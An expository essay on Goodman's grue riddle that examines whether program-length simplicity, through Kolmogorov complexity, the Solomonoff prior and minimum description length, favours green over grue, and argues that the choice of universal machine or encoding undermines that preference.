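# Does algorithmic simplicity solve Goodman's grue problem? Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and minimum description length

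## What is the grue problem, and why look to simplicity for an answer?

The grue problem is a puzzle about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set it out in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Most people would conclude that the next one will be green too. Goodman constructed a rival hypothesis that fits the same emeralds equally well but implies that emeralds first examined after a certain date will be blue. The problem is to explain why hardly anyone takes this rival seriously.

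A natural reply is that the grue hypothesis is needlessly complex. Since the 1960s mathematicians have had an exact measure of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a given sequence. This measure may seem to turn that reply into a solution.

### Goodman's riddle

The older problem of induction comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that what has happened does not logically restrict what will happen. Goodman thought philosophers had wasted much effort looking for a guarantee that does not exist. In his view, deductive logic has no such guarantee either. Logicians drop a rule if it allows inferences they cannot accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. If the same goes for induction, the remaining task is to write down the rules that separate good inductive inferences from bad ones.

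An obvious candidate is the rule that a generalisation gains support from its instances, which the philosopher Carl Hempel had carefully formalised. Goodman objected that some generalisations gain no support from their instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men are. The two inferences have the same logical form, so something else must make the copper inference a good one.

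An object is *grue* if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. *Bleen* is defined the same way with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds are instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations disagree about every emerald first examined after t.

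The instance rule supports almost any other prediction just as easily. Goodman let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, so the rule supports the prediction that roses examined later will be blue.

The definition does not require any stone to change colour. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, retells the riddle with emeralds that are green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, which sounds like a change. The two versions predict the same list of colours for someone who looks at each emerald once and writes down its colour.

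### The two hypotheses as sequences

That list is all the riddle needs. Take the emeralds in the order in which someone observes them, and write 0 for a green one and 1 for a blue one. The green hypothesis is then the sequence that consists of zeros for ever. The grue hypothesis is a run of t zeros followed by ones for ever, where t now stands for a place in the sequence, the switch point, and no longer for a date. With a switch point of 5 the two look like this:

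- Green hypothesis: 0000000000...
- Grue hypothesis: 0000011111...

Every switch point gives a separate grue hypothesis, so the green hypothesis has infinitely many such rivals. The model leaves out the geology and everything else a real observer would know about emeralds, but it keeps the feature that makes the riddle hard, which is that the green and grue sequences agree on every observation so far.

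Goodman aimed the riddle at Hempel's theory, which did not use probabilities, but it comes back in Bayesian reasoning, where a person's beliefs have probabilities and evidence changes them by a fixed rule. The *prior* probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence comes in. Its *likelihood* is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Its *posterior* probability is the one it has once the evidence is in. For two hypotheses and evidence E, Bayes' rule in its odds form reads:

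P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = [P(green) / P(grue)] × [P(E | green) / P(E | grue)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Let E be a run of green emeralds that stops at or before the switch point. Both hypotheses predict this run, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If someone initially thinks green is 50 times as probable as grue with a switch point of 1,000, the odds are still 50 to 1 after ten green emeralds, and after a thousand. Observing emerald 1,001 would rule out one of these two hypotheses. But if it is green, the grue hypothesis with a switch point of 2,000 still has the same odds against green as it had at the start.

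Green emeralds can still support the green hypothesis. Elliott Sober (1994), in *No Model, No Inference*, points out that they raise the probability of both hypotheses, provided the observations were not certain beforehand. If the green hypothesis starts at 0.2, the grue hypothesis at 0.01, and the evidence had a prior probability of 0.5, observing the evidence doubles the probability of each hypothesis, to 0.4 and 0.02. The green hypothesis gains more in absolute terms only because it started with a higher probability.

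So the prior decides everything, and a Bayesian who wants to favour green has to give it the higher prior, as many do. Sven Neth's *Random Emeralds*, forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, quotes the worry that this merely writes a prejudice against grue into the formalism. Sober shares the worry. He argues that if a prior only reports how confident somebody feels, it is just a fact about that person, and he doubts that anyone can assign an objective prior without knowing the chance process that gave emeralds their colours. He thinks people prefer green because they already hold theories about the world, for instance that emeralds share a physical structure that fixes their colour. Someone who appeals to simplicity hopes for a reason to favour green that does not depend on knowing anything about emeralds.

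### Two emeralds, three priors

A case small enough to work by hand shows how much depends on the prior. In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth (2026) considers an observer who will see just two emeralds, each green (G) or blue (B). The possible sequences are GG, GB, BG and BB. Before looking, the observer has no information about which will occur.

One way to represent that ignorance is to give each sequence a probability of 1/4. This uniform prior makes learning impossible. If the first emerald is green, GG and GB remain and are equally probable, so the probability that the second emerald is green is still 1/2. Lengthening the sequence does not help. With a uniform prior over sequences of 100 emeralds, an observer who has seen 99 green ones still gives the last one an even chance of being blue.

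Another way is to be indifferent about how many emeralds are green. The number is two, one or none, and each gets 1/3. Two sequences, GB and BG, contain exactly one green emerald, so they share their third and get 1/6 each. Now a green first emerald does teach something:

P(second green | first green) = P(GG) / [P(GG) + P(GB)] = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

The probability has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, which is the sort of learning people expect. It rises because the prior already made GG twice as probable as GB, and observing the first emerald rules out BG and BB without changing that ratio.

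Neth then applies the same method to the other vocabulary and calls it "gruesome indifference". Let an emerald be grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue. In the sequence GB both emeralds are grue, in BG both are bleen, and in GG and BB there is one of each. An observer who is indifferent about how many emeralds are *grue* gives 1/3 to GB, 1/3 to BG, and 1/6 each to GG and BB. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

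| Prior | GG | GB | BG | BB | Probability of a second green after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over sequences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Uniform over number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Uniform over number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The prior that favours grue has no obvious defect. It favours neither colour before any emerald is observed, since the first and second emeralds are each as likely to be blue as green. Someone who uses it also learns from experience in the ordinary way, but about grue, since seeing a grue first emerald raises the probability of a grue second one to 2/3. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet they lead to opposite predictions. We cannot choose between them by indifference alone, because we first have to decide what to be indifferent about.

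### The simplicity answer and Goodman's reply

Simplicity looks like the obvious tie-breaker here. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Explaining "all emeralds are grue" to an English speaker requires mentioning two colours and a date, while "all emeralds are green" requires only one colour. The grue hypothesis has an extra complication for which there is no evidence, so it deserves a lower prior.

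Goodman replied that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are basic. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, and had no words for green and blue, would have to define a thing as green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. That definition mentions a date too. For them, "all emeralds are grue" would be the plain hypothesis, and "all emeralds are green" would mean that emeralds examined before t are grue and all others are bleen.

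The symmetry is exact, because the two hypotheses swap sequences if these people write 0 for a grue emerald and 1 for a bleen one. An emerald that is green after the switch point is bleen, so the green hypothesis becomes t zeros followed by ones for ever, and the grue hypothesis becomes zeros for ever.

Goodman also considered a rule that acceptable generalisations must not mention any particular time or place. Taken literally, this rule does not exclude grue, because "all emeralds are grue" mentions neither. If the rule also bans every sentence that is *equivalent* to one that mentions a time or place, it bans everything, since even "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". Rudolf Carnap, a leading figure in the logic of induction, proposed in 1947 to admit only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions refer to no particular thing, place or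 time. Goodman replied that whether a predicate is qualitative depends on which predicates one starts from, and called qualitativeness "an entirely relative matter".

The reply shows that nobody can favour green by counting the words or dates in a sentence unless something settles the vocabulary first, but it doesn't show that green and grue are equal in every respect. Goodman himself thought grue an ill-behaved predicate and wanted a criterion that would exclude it. He proposed *entrenchment*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, by Daniel Cohnitz and Marcus Rossberg, explains as a predicate's track record. People have used "green", and words that apply to the same things, in far more past predictions than "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should choose the one with the better entrenched predicate. This makes good induction depend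 on the history of a language, which will probably not satisfy a reader who wants to know whether that history favoured the right predicates.

### Simplicity as program length

The simplicity answer lacks a measure of simplicity that does not depend on a community's vocabulary. The measure should also be general, because grue is only one of infinitely many such predicates, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that disposing of that one example would not solve the riddle. Scientists have exact versions of Occam's razor, but mostly for particular tasks. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of fitting a curve to noisy data, where statisticians add a penalty for complicated polynomials. This penalty works well for polynomials but does not apply to hypotheses about emeralds.

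The general measure comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. It appears able to carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Other attempts to define "fixed procedure" have covered the same calculations.

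Some Turing machines, called *universal machines*, can imitate all the others. A universal machine reads a string of bits, called a *program*, and follows its instructions to carry out a calculation. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

Any given output has infinitely many programs, since one can always pad a program with useless steps. The length of the shortest is what matters. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the universal machine U print x:

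K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Marcus Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, illustrates Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a string of one million ones. A short program can print it by writing "1" a million times. A million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give a string whose shortest program has to contain more or less the whole string. One drawback of K is that no procedure can calculate it for every string. A short program for a string is enough to show that the string is simple, but it is in general impossible to show that no shorter program exists.

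The same idea applies to an endless sequence if we use the shortest program that goes on printing it forever. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, a program for the green hypothesis needs one instruction, to keep printing 0. A program for the grue hypothesis has to print 0 until t and then keep printing 1, so it has to keep count and contain either the number t or a way to compute it. The grue program is longer in any familiar programming language.

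Measuring simplicity by program length looked like an escape from Goodman's reply. "Grue" is a short word only because its speakers already know the definition. A program has to contain whatever it needs beyond the machine's own rules, and this adds to its length. The measure also covers every hypothesis whose predictions a computer can generate, so nobody has to design a new penalty for each subject. The length of the shortest program for a string does depend on which universal machine runs it, but changing machines alters that length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, cite this stability as what makes K "an excellent universal complexity measure", and Hutter (2011), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls it objective. If that is right, the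 prior odds between green and grue could come from program length rather than from anyone's vocabulary. This could be done through the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to sequences with short programs, or through minimum description length, a rule that picks the hypothesis with the shortest total description of itself and the data.

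## How do Solomonoff induction and minimum description length favour green?

Program length measures how simple a hypothesis is, and in the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave a rule for converting it into a prior probability. Each extra bit of program halves the prior, so green starts out far more probable than grue on any machine where its program is much shorter.

### The Solomonoff prior

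Imagine feeding a universal machine a program made of coin flips, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. A particular 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 attempts, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. It is the sum of the chances of all the programs that would do this:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

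A program is minimal for x if the machine has to read every bit of it to print x. Without that condition, the sum would also include every copy of the program with unused bits added to the end. The programs do not have to stop, so "keep printing 0" contributes to the probability of every string of zeros.

Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) reaches the same formula without mentioning simplicity at the start. Suppose some program of at most 50 bits generates everything we observe. If we pad every shorter program to exactly 50 bits in every possible way and treat all the resulting programs as equally likely, a 20-bit program accounts for 2^30 of them, because its last 30 bits can be anything, while a 50-bit program accounts for one. Indifference between the 50-bit programs therefore produces a preference for short ones. In Neth's two-emerald example, indifference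 gave different answers depending on what it was applied to, and Solomonoff applies it to programs.

To predict the next bit b after a string x, divide one value of M by another:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

No program can compute M, just as none can compute K. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the contribution of each one that prints x. But a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print x tomorrow, and no general method can identify which programs will. This matters less for the grue problem than it might seem, because the argument involves comparing only a few simple programs.

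### A billion to one

Fix one machine, and suppose that its shortest program for the green hypothesis has 20 bits and its shortest program for a certain grue hypothesis has 50. The lengths are invented for illustration. Let the switch point be a number near one million with no pattern in its digits, so that 25 of the 50 bits state the number and the other 25 hold the instructions. If each hypothesis gets the weight of its shortest program, the prior odds are

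2^(−20) / 2^(−50) = 2^30 = 1,073,741,824

or about a billion to one in favour of green. As with any other prior, green emeralds leave these odds unchanged until the switch point.

An observer who uses M nevertheless learns from green emeralds. Each one rules out the grue hypothesis that predicted blue at that place in the sequence, along with many stranger sequences. The initial probabilities of all the rivals have a finite sum, so the total for those not yet ruled out approaches zero.

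Hutter's 2007 paper also gives a limit on the total error. The green program always contributes 2^(−20), so the probability of a run of zeros never falls below that, however long the run. Therefore, if every emerald is green, the amounts by which M's probability for green falls short of 1 at each place in the endless sequence add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. The shortfall can be more than 1 per cent at fewer than 1,400 places, though the limit doesn't determine where they are.

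The Solomonoff prior gives the hypothesis that all emeralds are green a positive probability from the beginning, so evidence can confirm it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule of succession starts from a uniform prior over the proportion of green emeralds. After n green ones, it gives the next emerald a 1/(n + 2) probability of being blue, which seems reasonable, but the probability that *all* future emeralds are green stays at zero however many green ones have come up. Hutter shows this with black ravens in place of green emeralds.

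### Li and Vitányi's treatment of grue

The computer scientists Ming Li and Paul Vitányi applied this machinery directly to Goodman's riddle. Their paper *Philosophical Issues in Kolmogorov Complexity* devotes a section to the grue emerald paradox, with the year 2000 as the switch date. They dismiss some earlier solutions as far-fetched, including the proposal to prefer hypotheses that do not depend on time.

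Li and Vitányi start from Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a prior but not where to get one. They then treat scientific theories as programs whose output begins with the observations so far. If we knew the true probability distribution over sequences, we could use it to predict the next symbol. We don't, so they use M instead. They justify this by dominance: for any rival in a very large class, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. M's predictions therefore almost always converge to those of the true distribution if that distribution is computable.

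Simplicity enters at the last step, because M gives more probability to strings with short programs. So if S is the sequence so far, and S followed by 0 has a shorter program than S followed by 1, we should consider 0 more likely to come next. If the two programs are about equally long, we should be roughly indifferent. Li and Vitányi conclude that the grue paradox "disappears under this paradigm".

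Li and Vitányi reach their conclusion without writing out the two programs or comparing their lengths, and the comparison is more delicate than their wording suggests. A program that prints exactly 1,001 zeros and then stops has to contain the number 1,001, and a program that prints 1,000 zeros followed by a one has to contain the number 1,000. The Kolmogorov complexity of these finite strings therefore gives green hardly any advantage. Green's advantage comes only from programs that run forever, because "keep printing 0" does not have to contain a number. Both M and Li and Vitányi's definition of a theory include such programs, so the argument can be repaired, but the common approximation of M(x) as 2^(−K(x)) is too rough for this problem.

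They also leave out the choice of machine in their section on grue, although, as Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), some universal machines make the grue sequence the simpler one. Earlier, they introduce Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest program "say in FORTRAN", and they offer Turing machine codes as an alternative in a footnote.

In *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Li and Vitányi (1992) recall Karl Popper's complaint that Occam's razor is useless without a proper measure of simplicity. For instance, is x^100 + 1 more complicated than a general polynomial of degree 17? They reply that, with program length as the measure, the principle "can be given objective contents". Whether this is true for grue depends on the choice that their other essay does not discuss.

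### Minimum description length

Since nobody can compute M, anyone who wants to use the idea needs a substitute. The best known is minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed. It selects the hypothesis with the smallest total of two lengths: the bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the bits needed to state the data with its help. Li and Vitányi derive it from Bayes' rule in a few lines. For a hypothesis H and data D, the rule is

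P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Take the negative logarithm of both sides, to base 2:

−log P(H | D) = −log P(D | H) − log P(H) + log P(D)

The most probable hypothesis is the one that makes the left side smallest. The term log P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so we can drop it, which leaves

−log P(D | H) − log P(H)

Both terms are lengths in bits. With the Solomonoff prior, P(H) is roughly 2^(−K(H)), so −log P(H) is about the length of the shortest program for H. The other term is the length of the data when encoded with the code that would be best if H were true. This code gives shorter labels to more probable outcomes, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits and a certain outcome takes none.

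In most applications the two terms trade off against each other. Li and Vitányi give the example of fitting a polynomial to noisy points. If each coefficient takes c bits to state, a polynomial with more coefficients has a longer description, but it may fit the points better and so shorten the description of the errors. An extra coefficient shortens the total description only if it saves more than c bits in describing the errors.

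Grue is different because both likelihoods are 1 before the switch point. Since −log 1 is 0, neither hypothesis needs any bits to encode the data. The table also includes a third hypothesis, that a fair coin decides the colour of each emerald, which is assumed to take 10 bits to state. It gives each colour a probability of 1/2, so each emerald adds one bit to its total.

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Total after 5 green emeralds | Total after 100 green emeralds |
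|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10 | 15 | 110 |
| Green | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Grue | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The evidence moves the coin hypothesis from best of the three to worst, but it leaves the gap between green and grue at 30 bits, equivalent to odds of 2^30 to one in favour of green. MDL therefore chooses green over grue only because the green hypothesis has a shorter description, and the description lengths were fixed before anyone saw an emerald.

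### Yudkowsky's Occam's razor

Many people outside academic philosophy know this argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence. His essay *Occam's Razor* (2007) doesn't mention emeralds, but by November 2011 a commenter had linked to it under "Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue", a post on the rationalist community's website LessWrong.

Yudkowsky first points out that a short word like "grue" can hide a long definition. His own example is the explanation "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it", which is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. Thor's anger is easier to explain to people than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulates the equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind.

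He also gives a reason why each extra bit of program length should halve a hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to give exactly this result fits 64 times better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If storing six outcomes in a program lowered its prior probability by less than a factor of 64, we would sooner or later conclude that every fair coin is fixed. So each stored bit has to lower the prior by at least as much as it can improve the fit. The grue program is penalised for the 25 bits that specify its switch point, but until the switch those bits don't make it fit the data any better than the green program.

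Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021, written in 2015) adds a more general argument. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so at most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, but only finitely many at each level of complexity, then beyond some level every hypothesis must have a probability below 1 per cent. The same is true of any other threshold, so in the long run more complex hypotheses have to be less probable.

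This is correct, but it gives little support to green. Ashley, the sceptical character in the dialogue, objects that the argument would work with any way of counting complications, and her partner Blaine largely concedes this. The argument implies that all but finitely many grue hypotheses are very improbable, but not that green is more probable than any particular one of them. A prior that gave probability one half to the grue hypothesis with a switch point of 1,000 would also be consistent with this conclusion. Favouring green requires the specific claim that green has the shorter program.

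### Easily described switch points

If we accept that claim and use a machine on which the green program is very short, the probability of blue still falls unevenly as green emeralds accumulate, because we measure simplicity by the length of programs.

Consider the program "print n zeros, then a one". It has to contain the number n, and the shortest way to state n takes K(n) bits. The instructions add some fixed number of bits, c, which does not depend on n. This one program therefore guarantees that the string of n zeros and a one has a probability of at least 2^(−K(n)−c). To get the probability of blue after n greens, we divide by the probability of n zeros, which is at most 1, so the result cannot be smaller:

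M(blue | n greens) ≥ 2^(−c) × 2^(−K(n))

In a 2009 list of open problems, Hutter states the general form of this bound. For any sequence, M assigns the wrong bit at position t a probability of at least about 2^(−K(t)). For the green sequence, the 2007 paper adds a matching upper bound, so the probability of blue after n greens equals 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. For most n, this is at most about 1/n. But K(n) rises unevenly with n because some large numbers have very short descriptions.

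One of them is 2^20, or 1,048,576. The patternless switch point in the earlier example took 25 bits to state, but "2 to the power of 20" might take only 10. That shortens the grue program from 50 bits to 35, and the odds in favour of green drop from a billion to one to 2^15, or about 33,000 to one. Under this prior, a change to blue after exactly 1,048,576 emeralds is about 33,000 times as probable as a change after a typical number nearby.

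Hutter admits that this looks odd but does not think it absurd. People expected serious software failures on 1 January 2000 because the year was a round number, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. The limit on total error also means that M cannot give blue a high probability at many places. These are fair points about sequences in general, but they only weakly defend how M treats emeralds. We have no reason to think that an emerald's colour depends on whether its place in the sequence is a power of two, and most people would find a switch at 2^20 just as far-fetched as a switch at any nearby number.

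Hutter's more useful reply is that observers rarely know where a sequence began. Nobody knows exactly how many emeralds people have examined, and averaging over the possible totals would flatten the peaks. This works for a switch after a certain number of emeralds, but not for one on a calendar date, such as Li and Vitányi's year 2000, if the observer knows the date of each observation.

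## Does the preference for green survive a change of language?

The odds of a billion to one in favour of green came from a single universal machine, on which the green program was 20 bits long and the grue program 50. These lengths vary between machines, but people who measure simplicity by program length rely on a theorem that limits the difference. The size of that limit therefore matters for the grue problem.

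### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. According to the invariance theorem there is a number c, which depends only on U and V, such that for every string x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof relies on V being universal, which means that some finite string of bits, a translator, makes V run whatever follows as a program for U. Putting the translator in front of any program for x on U gives a program for x on V, so the shortest program on V is longer than the shortest on U by at most the translator's length. The same argument with the machines swapped proves the other half, and c is the length of the longer translator. A translator is like an interpreter written in one programming language for another, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the programs it runs.

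A version of the theorem also holds for the Solomonoff prior. With a translator of c bits, every program for x on U has a counterpart on V that is c bits longer and so has 2^(−c) times the weight. Hence M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_U(x). The same holds with U and V swapped, so each prior dominates the other.

A constant of 30 bits hardly matters for a string whose shortest program has a million bits. Hutter calls Kolmogorov complexity K nearly independent of the machine, but he puts "only" in quotation marks when he writes that changing the machine alters K "only" by a constant. The quotation marks are appropriate for emeralds, because 30 bits is a large difference when the programs being compared have 20 and 50 bits.

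### Building a gruesome machine

Let V be a machine that runs its program on U, leaves the first t bits of output unchanged, and inverts the rest. Here t is the patternless switch point near one million from the earlier example.

V is universal because it can imitate any machine T. For each T, there is another machine that runs T and inverts its output after place t, and U has a translator that lets it imitate that machine. When V runs the same translator, it inverts the output after place t a second time, which restores T's output.

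On U, the 20-bit green program prints zeros forever. On V, the same program prints t zeros and then ones, which is the grue sequence. The 50-bit grue program prints the green sequence on V, because V turns its ones back into zeros. Grue therefore has the shorter program on V. No other program can reverse this, because V's programs for any sequence are exactly U's programs for that sequence with every bit after the first t flipped.

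| Hypothesis | Bits on U | Bits on V |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20 | 50 |
| Grue with switch point t | 50 | 20 |
| Grue with an unrelated switch point | 50 | about 80 |

The priors are mirror images too. M_V gives a string the probability that M_U gives to the same string with its bits inverted after place t. It follows that

M_V(blue | t greens) = M_U(green | t greens)

Someone who uses V therefore expects emerald t + 1 to be blue exactly as strongly as someone who uses U expects it to be green. Inverting the bits after place t doesn't change a string of t bits or fewer, so the two observers give the same probability to every possible run of colours up to emerald t, and neither has a better record of prediction up to that point.

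This is consistent with the invariance theorem. A translator that makes U behave like V has to contain t, which takes 25 bits, and an instruction to invert, which takes about 5 in this example. The total of 30 bits is the difference in length between the green and grue programs on U. In effect, the 50-bit grue program on U is this translator followed by the green program.

Users of U and V can each object that the other machine has t built into its rules. Relative to V, U is the machine that inverts every bit after place t, and describing U on V also takes 30 bits. Goodman made the same reply about vocabularies. Anyone who wants to exclude V needs a separate argument that some machines are more natural than others.

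Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* states the objection in terms of programming languages. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a counter and a second loop. The constant sequence has the shorter program because Python's basic operations include printing a fixed symbol. In a language whose basic print command switched from 0 to 1 after ten uses, the constant sequence would need a counter instead. Neth concludes that, without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff's framework gives no reason to predict another zero after a run of zeros.

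### Recoding the emeralds

Keeping the machine U but writing 0 for a grue emerald and 1 for a bleen one produces the same reversal. This change of code swaps the two sequences, as it did for Goodman's imaginary speakers, so grue now takes 20 bits and green takes 50. The resulting probabilities are identical to those of V with the original code, because both methods invert every bit after place t.

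Neth mentions the choice of code in a footnote but sets it aside because the choice of machine raises the worry more directly. The choice of code deserves more weight in the grue problem. Even if everyone agreed to use the same universal machine, they would still have to decide what a 0 stands for, because the machine's rules don't specify how to encode observations of emeralds. Solomonoff had objected that the probabilities in Carnap's inductive logic depended heavily on the language used to describe the universe. He believed that his own theory overcame this difficulty, but it starts from data that somebody has already encoded in symbols.

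Minimum description length has the same weakness, since its choice between green and grue depends only on the lengths of their descriptions. With V's lengths, it selects grue. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that a suitable code is always available because every probability distribution corresponds to a code. For example, Neth's "gruesome indifference" over two emeralds gave green-then-blue a probability of 1/3 and two greens 1/6. The matching ideal code uses 1.58 bits for green-then-blue and 2.58 for two greens, so someone with this prior can truthfully claim to prefer the shorter description.

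The invariance theorem doesn't remove the need to choose a machine or a code. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026), a mathematical paper on selecting models by description length, proves that changing the machine shifts its selection criteria by at most a constant, but warns that this constant "does not make a choice from finite data canonical".

### Does evidence make the choice of machine irrelevant?

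The usual reply is that a bad choice of machine does only temporary damage, because observations correct it. The limit on total error, which was about 13.9 for U, supports this reply. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that an observer gives to green when every emerald is green. Their product never falls below 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest green program, so

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ... − ln pₙ ≤ K × ln 2

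Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, the total shortfall from certainty is also at most K × ln 2, which is about 34.7 on V, where K is 50. This total is finite, so an observer who starts with V also ends up confidently predicting green.

V's user makes the same small errors as U's user for the first t emeralds, then one very large error, but expects green again after a few more green emeralds. If we count only the shortest program for each hypothesis, V gives a green emerald t + 1 a probability of about one in a billion. The negative logarithm of that is 20.8, which accounts for the whole difference between the two limits. A grue hypothesis with an unrelated switch point takes about 80 bits on V, because its program needs the translator as well as its own 50 bits. V therefore still favours green over it by about a billion to one, as the last row of the table shows.

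This limits how badly V can do, but it does not help with Goodman's question. The two observers disagree about emerald t + 1, and the large error occurs on that emerald. They can settle the dispute with evidence only by observing the emerald whose colour they were trying to predict.

No single limit on the damage holds for all machines. Suppose people have seen a million green emeralds and use a machine W with 1,000 reserved programs. A program that starts with 1 makes W print the grue sequence that switches after emerald 1,000,000. One that starts with 01 gives the switch after emerald 1,000,001, one that starts with 001 gives the next, and so on. If a program starts with 1,000 zeros, W runs the rest of it on U, so the zeros act as a translator for U and W is universal. But W's user gives each of the next 1,000 emeralds a probability of at least one half of being blue, even if they all turn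 out green. The green program has 1,020 bits on W, so the limit on total error is about 707. With a million reserved programs instead of 1,000, these bad predictions would last for a million emeralds.

Theorists usually deal with the constant by leaving it out of their claims. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the normal practice as treating the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for every such machine. The paper's own theory likewise counts only machine-independent results as predictions. This position is consistent, but the colour of the next emerald depends on the machine, so on this view algorithmic probability makes no prediction about it.

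The constants can also be very large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on sequences from one machine's prior and tested on sequences from another's. The guarantee keeps its form, but its training-error term can grow by a factor of 4^c, which is about 10^18 for a constant c of 30 bits. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee does not rule out one that large.

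### Convergence without simplicity

A more general convergence result covers sequences with an element of chance. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they give probability zero to the same events. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, the largest disagreement between the two priors about any future event therefore almost surely shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

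"Almost surely" allows exceptions, provided the priors give the whole set of them probability zero. Such exceptions exist, and Joel Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) extends earlier proofs that Solomonoff's predictor fails to converge on certain random sequences. These failures do not affect the all-green sequence, which has positive probability on every universal machine and is therefore subject to the error limit above.

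The more serious difficulty is the order in which we choose the machines and the data. Sterkenburg points out that if we first fix two machines and then take longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero. The complexities under U and V differ by at most 30 bits, which is 0.00003 bits per emerald after a million emeralds. But if we first fix the sequence and then choose two machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it "can be literally anything". Goodman's problem is of the second kind, because we already have our green emeralds and are asking which machine to use to predict the next one.

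Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity has anything to do with the success of Solomonoff's method. The proof that the method converges uses dominance, which V's prior has as much as U's does. These priors also don't have to be described in terms of short programs. Earlier the machine's input came from a fair coin, so a program's weight depended only on its length. A biased coin would give some programs more weight than others of the same length. A theorem that Sterkenburg cites shows that, over all suitable universal machines, a biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as a fair one. He concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to dominance as an explanation of good prediction.

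This damages the simplicity answer to grue more than the existence of V alone does. The Solomonoff prior is proven to eventually learn any computable pattern, whichever universal machine is used. The preference for green comes from green having a short program on U, and the proof doesn't use that fact. The convergence theorems are therefore not evidence that the preference for green is correct.

### Neth's dilemma

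Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that agreement in the long run would give the Solomonoff priors a valuable kind of objectivity. He objects that nobody can use these priors, because no program can compute them. Defenders of the priors reply that we can use computable approximations, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence.

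The argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior, the construction builds a sequence one symbol at a time. At each place, it calculates the probability that the prior gives to 1, then writes 1 if this is below one half and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the prior is. Yet the prior never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable prior therefore has some computable pattern that it can never learn. For the uniform prior, which always gives 1 a probability of exactly one half, the construction writes 0 every time and produces the green hypothesis.

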